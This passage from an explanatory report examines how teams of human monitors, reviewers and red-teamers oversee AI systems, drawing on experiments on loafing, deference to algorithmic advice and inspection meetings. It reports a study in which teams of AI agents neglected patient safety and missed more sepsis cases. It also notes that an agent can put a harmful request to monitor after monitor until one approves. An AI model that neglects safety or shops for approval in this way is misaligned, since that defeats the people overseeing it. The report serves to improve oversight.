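| 70% | 91% | 77% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 93% | 9% |

Good monitors leave few failures for a partner to find, so a small loss of effort is enough to cancel the gain from adding a partner. If people working alone in the 2018 experiments were already finding most of the failures, this may be why the pairs gained nothing. Another possible reason is that partners missed the same failures.

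If an AI agent goes for weeks without a serious fault, a laboratory has nothing to score the monitors on and so cannot give them feedback. It could plant known faults in the agent's activity logs and tell each monitor how many they personally found. It could also record which logs each monitor opened, as the chemical-plant software recorded clicks. The experiments lasted less than a working day. Over longer periods, monitors who never received the promised feedback would presumably stop expecting it.

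### One check after another

Many organisations have one person check an output and then pass it to a second. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* explains why the order could matter when people inspect images in turn. The first inspector has a reason to stay careful if the second will see their marks. The second, seeing a reliable partner's marks, may relax, especially as trust builds. This is a hypothesis, but earlier experiments fit it. People did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and some worked harder to make up for a poor one.

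The danger should therefore be greatest when the first reviewer is excellent, which is also when the second has least to find. Suppose 2 in 100 outputs are faulty and the first reviewer catches 70% of the faults without raising false alarms. Only about one in 160 of the outputs that reach the second reviewer unmarked is then faulty. If the second reviewer's catch rate slips from 70% to 52.5% while the first's stays at 70%, together they will catch about 86% of the faults, compared with 91% if both stay careful and 77% if both relax.

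In a blinded check, the second reviewer can't see the first one's verdict. This removes one reason to relax, but the second reviewer still knows that somebody else has already looked.

### Can more monitors make a system less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan took the argument further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to act. Any new guard might also be working for the attackers, and one insider can undo the work of all the others. People who feel better protected may also take more risks, like drivers who speed up once they have seat belts.

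To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that if each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, total effectiveness rises higher than under Sagan's assumption and never collapses. The figures below follow from these two assumptions and a third, also from Bunn, of a loss of 5%.

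| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn knew of no public data on how strong the effect is, and pointed out that adding guards can also help. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight as part of a larger force. Bunn suggested settling the question with evidence from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already had to undergo.

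In the monitoring experiments, adding a second person who expected no individual feedback reduced each monitor's checks or catches by about a quarter, more than any column in the table assumes for the second guard. Those experiments tested no more than two people together, but Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. There is good reason to expect each extra monitor to add less than the one before, but much less evidence that a fifth would make the team as a whole perform worse.

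*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that a smaller group would have been more likely to notice the error. A single crash can't show that, because it leaves out the faults the reviewers did catch.

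Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's argument on a computer and found that insiders made security fall as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. AI oversight has a similar weakness if every monitor can approve an agent's requests alone, so it is much safer to add monitors who can raise an alarm but can't give permission. Suppose each of five monitors would wrongly approve a particular harmful request 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the agent can ask them one after another until somebody agrees, it has a 41% chance of approval.

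### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match. The rule depends on the assumption that each checks as carefully as one person would alone. In the European Commission's current text, both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the rule covers only "remote" identification systems.

These systems identify people without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face from a security camera with a database. According to the European Commission, facial recognition at a stadium entrance falls outside the category because visitors have to step in front of the system to get in. The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

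In the earlier example, two independent checkers who each wrongly confirmed 20 of every 100 false matches let through only 4 as a pair. If each checker rejected a quarter fewer false matches because a colleague would also look, each would wrongly confirm 40 and the pair would let through 16, little better than the 20 that one careful checker would let through alone.

Separate verification should at least stop one checker from persuading the other. But the article doesn't specify whether the second checker may know the first one's verdict, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the checkers how accurate they are individually. An organisation could follow the rule and still reproduce the conditions under which Cymek's pairs did no better than one person.

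Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and this may help more. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who learned about this bias and the errors it causes followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, showing the word "Verify" on the display, and adding a second crew member each had no reliable effect. Confirming a false match is the same kind of error, since the person accepts what the system proposes. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events students missed, so it may help less when monitors must notice a fault that no system has flagged.

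### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

In teams of AI agents, too, it can happen that no particular agent takes responsibility for safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave programming jobs to either a single Claude model or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

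With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the three behaviours accounted for much less of them.

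Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Cymek's human pairs had also been told that both partners were responsible, and they still checked less. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, did help. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a lead than with an ordinary team, about the same gain as using a single agent. The lead worked better with some models than others, and the most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

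These agents worked on separate parts of a program, so they were not redundant monitors of one process. They were also all Claude models, and they may have been keeping to their assigned tasks, whereas people would have been saving effort. Still, appointing a safety lead is similar to giving individual feedback, because both make it possible to trace a failure to someone. A laboratory with two human monitors could try making one of them answerable for every missed fault, but it would need to check how this affects the other, who might then have even less reason to look.

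## Groups that decide with an AI adviser

Overseers often have an AI's opinion to consider as well as their own. For example, a laboratory may use one model to grade another's answers and have people confirm the grades, or show reviewers a model's explanation of its own answer. Discussion could help a team notice that the AI is wrong, but it could also lead the team to give the AI's opinion more weight than its members would individually.

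### Predicting reoffending with an algorithm

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups and individuals advised by the same algorithm. They recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and earlier crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used. After some practice, 93 people judged six defendants alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each defendant in a text chat until they agreed.

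| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with groups doing anywhere from about 4 points worse to 9 points better. The algorithm alone was correct for 56.7% of the defendants in the pool, so neither groups nor individuals did noticeably better than someone who just copied it.

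Groups and individuals differed much more clearly in how often they followed the algorithm. In a pilot where people didn't see its advice, their answers matched it only 42% of the time, so the advice influenced both individuals and groups. Groups followed correct advice 13 percentage points more often than individuals did, but they also followed wrong advice 15 points more often. They gave the algorithm more weight but were no better at telling when it was right. Since it was right only slightly more than half the time, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

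The advice seems to have gained this influence partly through how groups used it in their chats. Some groups began their discussion with it, and one member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Others used it to break ties. In a case of car theft, one member leaned towards predicting that the defendant would reoffend, another predicted that he would not, and the third proposed, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". In another case, however, a group rejected the algorithm's prediction after one member pointed out that the defendant had committed only one earlier offence, as a juvenile. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the advice when their members hold weak, conflicting views, and reject it when someone strongly disagrees.

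Letting an algorithm break ties can be sensible when it and two people judge a case separately, because the result is a majority vote of three. But these participants had all seen the prediction before they formed a view, so it could influence the decision twice, by shaping their opinions and then by breaking the tie. Each group's chat also opened with an automatic message repeating the prediction, which people working alone did not get. Some of the groups' extra reliance on the algorithm may therefore come from the design of the chat rather than from discussion.

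Groups did better in one respect. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was only 2 points.

The experiment used COMPAS, which is old and weak compared with current AI, and the participants were online workers with no particular expertise. It compared groups with average individuals, and group members never judged the same defendants alone, so the results can't show whether a group matched its best member.

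### A devil's advocate, and advice that comes later

Having someone argue against the AI could help groups that defer to it too readily. In a follow-up, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave that job to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In their experiment, 350 people in 120 groups made the same kind of prediction with advice from a new prediction model. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes out of that model's training data. During the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

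Participants made their own predictions before seeing the model's, and the majority's final prediction counted as the group's. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, the devil's advocate challenged either the model's prediction or the majority's initial view, and it either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout.

Of the four versions, only the one that challenged the model's prediction throughout the discussion significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and with four versions tested, one such result could easily be luck. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The gain came mainly from defendants like those in the training data, and much less from those the model was usually wrong about.

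The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest and were less satisfied with their teammates' contributions. A laboratory that chose between these methods by asking its reviewers might therefore drop the most accurate one.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, varied when groups received an AI's advice. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with help from a simulated AI. The researchers had written its answers in advance, 13 of them right and 6 wrong. Each student first spent a minute on each puzzle alone. Some then saw the AI's answer and made a final choice by themselves, while others worked in groups of four. "AI-first" groups saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. "Group-first" groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

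| | Members' separate answers combined | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| Group-first groups | 50% | 75% |
| One person with the AI | – | 69.1% |
| The AI alone | – | 68.4% |

The group-first figures help separate the effect of discussion from the AI's. Discussion alone raised accuracy from 50% to about 58%, and the AI's answer then raised it to 75%.

These results are encouraging but very uncertain. There were only six or seven groups (the paper's figures are inconsistent), and their advantage over the AI was not statistically significant. The gap between the two kinds of group is less than one puzzle per group, and the AI-first groups had twice as long to discuss the AI's answer. This evidence is too weak to justify a laboratory's choice of order.

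Unlike the groups that used COMPAS, these groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer because of the AI's advice. One possible reason is that everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Another is that a member who spots a mistake in a logic puzzle can prove it to the others, whereas nobody can prove during a chat that a defendant won't reoffend.

### Counting the AI as a team member

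If the AI counts as a member of the team, strong synergy means beating the AI as well as the best human. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis cited in *READY or Not*. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, it found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the gap as 0.23 standard deviations.

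When humans were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Combinations also lost accuracy on decisions but gained on tasks such as creating content. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect, so the average loss may not hold for newer systems.

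A simple calculation shows how the result can reverse. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person switched 20% of the time. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the advised person's accuracy on a yes-or-no question is:

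ha + 0.80 × h(1 − a) + 0.34 × (1 − h)a

The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rejects wrong advice, and where the person accepts correct advice.

| Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice | Separate judgements, second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 81% | 88% |
| 75% | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| 60% | 90% | 71% | 79% |

In the first row, the person is better than the AI, and the advised person is better than both. In the second, the AI is better than the person, and the advised person is slightly worse than the AI. In the third, the advised person is 19 points worse than the AI, because people who are often wrong lose a lot by sticking to their own answers.

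The last column shows an alternative that Berger and colleagues tested. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This is a majority vote of three in which the last voter judges only the disputed cases. As the third row shows, this method still can't match an AI that is much better than the people.

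The real gains were smaller than those in the table, because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 human judgements and found that this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while an advised person worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra work. Berger and colleagues also recombined judgements from earlier experiments instead of running a live trial. In a live trial, people who knew that an AI and a colleague might also judge the case could put in less effort, as the paired monitors did.

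The more serious problem for overseers is that when the AI was wrong, separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. The method did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Questions that mislead an AI apparently often mislead people too.

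### Advice that people can check

A trial of legal work suggests that people can work well even with an AI that is better than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) deals with court rulings against people who haven't responded to a claim. In the trial, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews came from students with an AI assistant, which recommended a verdict on each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the case files.

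Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took 25.9% less time. They also scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that they roughly matched it. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that they should have done worse than the assistant, because the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. The quotations probably helped, since a student could confirm the date of a debtor's last payment by reading one line.

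Overall accuracy may not show how well reviewers catch faults. One requirement was that the files show who had owned the debt at each stage. Students with the assistant judged this correctly in 93% of reviews, compared with 88% for students without it. But only six of the 204 reviews in each condition involved a real defect, and both sets of students caught half of them. The assistant mainly stopped people from rejecting valid cases.

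Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions that are much harder to check. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question GPT-3.5 before giving their final answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. People got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have got 75% by accepting the answers it gave when asked directly.

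Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73% compared with 69%).

In the second study, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online, or about 16 hours per person in total. Half also had a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, so neither group did better than if it had accepted every GPT-4 answer, which would have scored 75%.

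The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues connect this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs. The same bias misled people in the hidden-profile experiments.

An earlier study found that people working with a model could beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't, because they could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, and the models in these studies were far weaker than those of late 2026.

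All of these participants worked alone. A team might do better if its members doubted different parts of an answer, but reviewers who all read the same persuasive explanation first would probably share a bias.

### When the AI is the most accurate member

Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and no human reviewer would get more than 80. A team that accepts every AI answer will score 95, matching the AI, its best member, but will catch none of the AI's five errors. If the reviewers instead reject 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, they will correct two errors but introduce nearly five new ones, and their accuracy will fall to about 92%.

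If every mistake matters equally, the team would do better to defer. But if wrongly accepting a bad answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one, the review is worth the loss in accuracy. That could easily be true of a change to a security system, where a false alarm wastes an hour and a missed fault may let an attacker in. It is less likely for a choice between two harmless replies to a user.

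The COMPAS experiment shows how average accuracy can overstate how well a team oversees an AI. If the algorithm had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have scored 72% and individuals 61%. But the groups would still have accepted 68% of its errors, compared with 53% for individuals. When the AI is the system under review, a team that approves everything equals its "best member", the AI, but provides no oversight.

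Deferring is also risky because an AI's record on familiar cases may not apply to new ones. In the devil's advocate experiment, participants practised on eight defendants like those in the model's training data, and the model was right about six of them. Participants could not tell from this practice that the model would be wrong about most Black defendants with fewer earlier crimes.

A team can send its disagreements with the AI for a closer check instead of deferring to the AI or overruling it. In the example of 100 questions, the reviewers would flag about seven answers. If the check settled all seven correctly, accuracy would rise to 97%, leaving the three errors that nobody flagged. The reviewers would need to form their own judgements before seeing the AI's answers, so that they were less likely to repeat its errors.

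The closer check also has to be more accurate than another ordinary opinion. Berger and colleagues could compare tiebreakers of different ability in five of their datasets. When the first person had middling accuracy, separate judgements beat AI advice by 9.7 points with a strong tiebreaker but fell 3.3 points short of it with a weak one. A laboratory with one outstanding reviewer may therefore benefit more from reserving that person for answers on which the AI and a colleague disagree.

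## Teams that audit and red-team AI models

Red-teamers can search for failures without having to agree, whereas a team that judges answers must settle on one verdict, so a member who is right can be overruled. If a laboratory merges its red-teamers' lists of failures and removes the duplicates, the merged list includes everything the best red-teamer found, plus any failures that only the others found.

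Beating the best member is too easy a test for a red team. A better test is whether the team finds more problems than a nominal group, meaning the same testers working separately for the same number of hours, with their findings merged. Merging findings takes little effort, so meetings and shared plans are worth the time only if they help the team find problems that the merged list would lack.

False alarms add up too, so someone always has to judge what a search turns up. If five testers each report four problems that turn out to be harmless, somebody may have to check 20 reports.

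Auditing mixes searching and judging more closely than red-teaming does. Auditors can pool their clues, as red-teamers pool the failures they find, but they then have to decide what the clues mean. A clue that only one auditor has may never come up in discussion, as in the hidden-profile experiments.

### How many faults an extra tester finds

The formula for whether a shared fact comes up in a discussion also works for searches. If each of n testers finds a particular fault with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

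1 − (1 − p)^n

Five testers find the fault 84% of the time if each has a 31% chance of finding it, but only 10% of the time if each has a 2% chance. At 2%, the laboratory would need about 92 testers to reach 84%.

Real systems have both kinds of fault. Suppose a model has 50 easy faults, which each tester finds with probability 0.31, and 50 hard ones, which each tester finds with probability 0.02:

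| Testers | Easy faults found | Hard faults found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| 10 | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| 20 | 50 | 17 | 67 |
| 100 | 50 | 43 | 93 |

The first five testers find 47 faults, and the next five add only 11. By then the easy faults have nearly run out, and each new tester mostly finds faults already reported. After that, a new tester's skill matters more than the number of testers added. A specialist who could find each hard fault with probability 0.31 would find about as many of them as 18 ordinary testers.

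A laboratory can use the overlap between its testers' lists to estimate roughly how many faults its model has. If one tester finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second tester found half of the first one's faults. If the second tester also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. But this method misses the hard faults. Two testers of the model in the table would find about 16.5 faults each, with nearly five in common, which suggests a total of about 56, although the model has 100.

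### Eight teams and 23 mathematics problems

A 2025 contest shows how far real teams can depart from the formula. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recruited about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts for a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of 300 very hard mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that they worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 of the problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The best three teams won prizes.

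The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, or between four and five, and most teams solved between three and six. Eight problems, about 35%, were solved by at least one team, and the other 15 were solved by none. If each team had had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81%, or nearly 19 problems. They fell far short because they mostly solved the same ones. The average team solved about 55% of the eight problems that any team solved.

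The other seven teams together therefore solved only about two problems that the best team had not. Some of that gain may have come from expertise that the best team lacked. Epoch AI tried to give every team an expert in at least one field, but no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. A laboratory might get part of the benefit of eight teams by choosing the members of one team more carefully.

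Nobody took the test alone, so the contest can't show whether any team beat its best mathematician. Even if some teams did, the reason might have been that one person had too little time to try every problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. At that pace, one person could work on about seven of the 23 problems in 4.5 hours, while a team of five could divide up all of them. To separate the effect of working together from that of extra hours, Epoch AI would have had to compare the teams' answers with the merged answers of people who worked alone on different problems.

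The contest also compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini, an AI model that solved five of the problems. Each of those five was also solved by at least one team. That comparison is now out of date, because models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

AI models are useful for studying search in another way, because a researcher can run the same one many times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports how many problems repeated runs solved at least once:

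| Runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

The last 16 of the 32 runs added about one percentage point to the share of problems solved. If each run had had an independent 29% chance on every problem, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and tried each another 100 times without success. Later models reached 94%, so a better solver must have been able to solve most of the problems that repeated runs could not.

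People differ from one another more than runs of the same model do, so adding testers probably helps more than adding runs. But five testers with the same training may repeat each other's work, as runs of one model do, and so add less than the size of the team suggests. Giving the best tester five times as long may also add less than expected. Koriat's participants mostly repeated their own answers a week later, and a tester who has run out of ideas may likewise repeat earlier attempts.

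### Do testers find more when they search together?

In the brainstorming experiments, people who worked separately usually produced more ideas than people in groups, mainly because group members had to wait for their turn to speak. Diehl and Stroebe isolated the effect of waiting in an experiment with 60 psychology students, who had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some worked face to face in groups of four, and some worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when anyone in their group of four was talking. In two of the three conditions with lights, students could speak only when nobody else was speaking. In the third, they could ignore the lights.

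| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Alone | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas, even when students couldn't hear one another and so couldn't be distracted or embarrassed. Each condition had only three sets of four students, but the difference between taking turns and speaking freely was far too large to be likely by chance. Talk filled only 73% of the face-to-face sessions, so a shortage of time alone doesn't explain the difference. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so while they wait to say one, they don't develop the next.

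The loss also affected good ideas. In the experiment with schoolboys, the researchers counted an idea as good if it scored well on both originality and feasibility. When the boys expected personal assessment, four working separately produced about 13 good ideas, compared with three for a group of four. The average idea was no better in either condition. Those who worked separately had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall. This supports having team members search separately even if a laboratory cares only about severe failures, provided that the number of severe failures found rises roughly in proportion to the number of other failures.

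A red team is less exposed to this problem than a brainstorming group, because each tester normally has a keyboard and can try things without waiting. The experiments are most relevant to planning meetings, where testers take turns to suggest what to look for. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a later review, describes three decades of research that started from the poor performance of interacting groups, so the basic finding does not rest on a few sets of students. (It appears as *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* in the research portal of the University of Groningen.)

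Dividing the work may also help. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people wrote down uses for an object and dropped them into a common box. People who believed each member had a different object produced more ideas than people who believed everyone had the same one. Nobody could trace an idea to its author in either case, so the difference came from whether people thought their own effort was needed. A laboratory could apply this by giving each tester a separate kind of failure to look for. But only one person would then search each area, so under the formula the team would be no more likely than that person alone to find the hard faults there.

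### Inspection meetings

Software engineers have tested meetings on a task much closer to red-teaming. In a traditional software inspection, several people read a design or code separately and then meet to go through it together. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues) describes two studies at AT&T that measured the share of faults first found at the meeting. The average was about 5% in 20 design inspections and 33% in more than 100 code inspections, although many of the code meetings found nothing new and some found as much as 80% of the faults.

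The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that those meetings were more useful. When McCarthy and colleagues asked developers how they worked, some said they looked for faults during the first reading and used the meeting to report them. Others read the code only to become familiar with it and looked for faults in the meeting. The second habit makes the meeting look productive because developers find faults there that they could have found during the first reading.

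People may also find new faults at a meeting because they are looking at the code for the second time. The researchers had usable notes on 40% of the code inspections, and in these only 30% of the faults first found at meetings came out of a visible discussion. If that share held for all the inspections, discussion accounted for roughly one fault in ten. The notes aren't conclusive, because a remark early in a meeting might help someone notice a fault an hour later.

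To test the explanation, McCarthy and colleagues designed an experiment in which some teams met in the second session, while members of the other teams read separately again. The participants were 21 graduate students in teams of three, and each session lasted up to two and a half hours. Porter later repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers. The inspections without a meeting found more faults, solely because the second separate reading turned up more new faults than the meetings did.

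*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports a similar comparison with 24 groups of three. Inspections with a meeting took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, though they produced fewer false alarms and participants preferred them. As with the devil's advocate that challenged an AI's predictions, people's satisfaction was a poor guide to which method worked best.

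Meetings can lose faults that a member has already found. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the faults that members of 31 teams listed before their meeting with the faults each team reported afterwards. The merged lists from before the meeting were better at every severity level, so the teams dropped more real faults than they added. Teams that put more effort into the meeting found more new faults there. A fault was less likely to be lost if several members had found it separately.

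That last result implies that meetings are most likely to drop the faults that are hardest to find, because usually only one tester has found them. In the earlier example with five testers, if at least one tester finds a fault, the chance that only one does is 42% for an easy fault and 96% for a hard one.

Teams may lose real faults and remove false alarms through the same habit, discarding reports that nobody else can confirm. A red team can avoid losing some of the real faults by keeping every report on the merged list until someone has tried to reproduce it, and by using meetings to check reports instead of to search for new faults. Reproducing a failure is usually easier with an AI model than with a paper design, because another tester can run the same input, although a model may not respond the same way every time.

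### Uneven success among testers

The formula treats testers as equally good, but they differ a great deal in how much they try and how well they do. The best-known early data come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to try to make chatbots say harmful things. The testers worked separately and made 38,961 attempts.

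About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the rest. These figures include failed attempts, so they aren't evidence that a few people found most of the failures. The company paid testers for each set of five conversations and let them do as many sets as they liked. Some of the busiest testers saved time by reusing one formula with small changes, so their many attempts contained few new ideas.

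Ganguli and colleagues estimated testers' skill separately, using a statistical model and another AI model's scores of how harmful the chatbot's replies were. Some testers were particularly effective and others were not. A laboratory therefore has some reason to look for its best testers, but it should rank them by the distinct failures they find, because the number of attempts mostly measures how long they worked.

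None of the 324 testers' 38,961 attempts checked whether the chatbots would write harmful programs, even though the chatbots had learned from computer code as well as text. Anthropic's own staff also tried the models informally and found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the collection. In the formula, p is zero for a type of failure that nobody in the crowd thinks of, and it stays zero however many similar people join. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more testers with specialist knowledge might have tried the missing attacks. They had kept the instructions short to encourage creativity.

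More recent exercises have been larger or more specialised. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out harmful actions, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

The 62,000 successes are a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the participants found, which matters more to a developer who wants to fix a model. The challenge covered 44 harmful behaviours, so there were at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of at least 64 successes each. Some successes within a combination may have exposed different flaws in the same model, but many were probably repeats.

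Small groups with relevant knowledge can have a very different success rate. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a study that recruited 20 people from stereotyped groups. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attempts to draw harmful replies from a model. Of these, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous, for an average of 2.6 successes per person. Participants found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, which might limit how long such testers can keep going.

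These 20 people succeeded in 63% of their attempts, nearly 20 times the rate of Gray Swan's participants, but the gap doesn't measure their relative skill because the two exercises used different models, looked for different failures and applied different standards of success. Neither figure shows how a team compares with its best member. To test that, a laboratory would need to give testers working alone and interacting teams the same model, hours and rules for counting failures.

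### Reviewers who disagree about what counts as a failure

Those rules matter because people often disagree about whether an attempt has succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 attempts on a five-point scale and compared their ratings with those of the original testers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Without the original testers' ratings, kappa for success or failure rose to 0.55.

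A kappa of 0.49 can mean a lot of disagreement. Testers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. If two reviewers each counted 35% of attempts as successes, they would agree on about 55% of attempts by chance. With a kappa of 0.49, they would agree on about 77%, and each would confirm only about two thirds of the successes the other had counted. A team could therefore appear to have 50% more successes just because a more lenient person checked its list.

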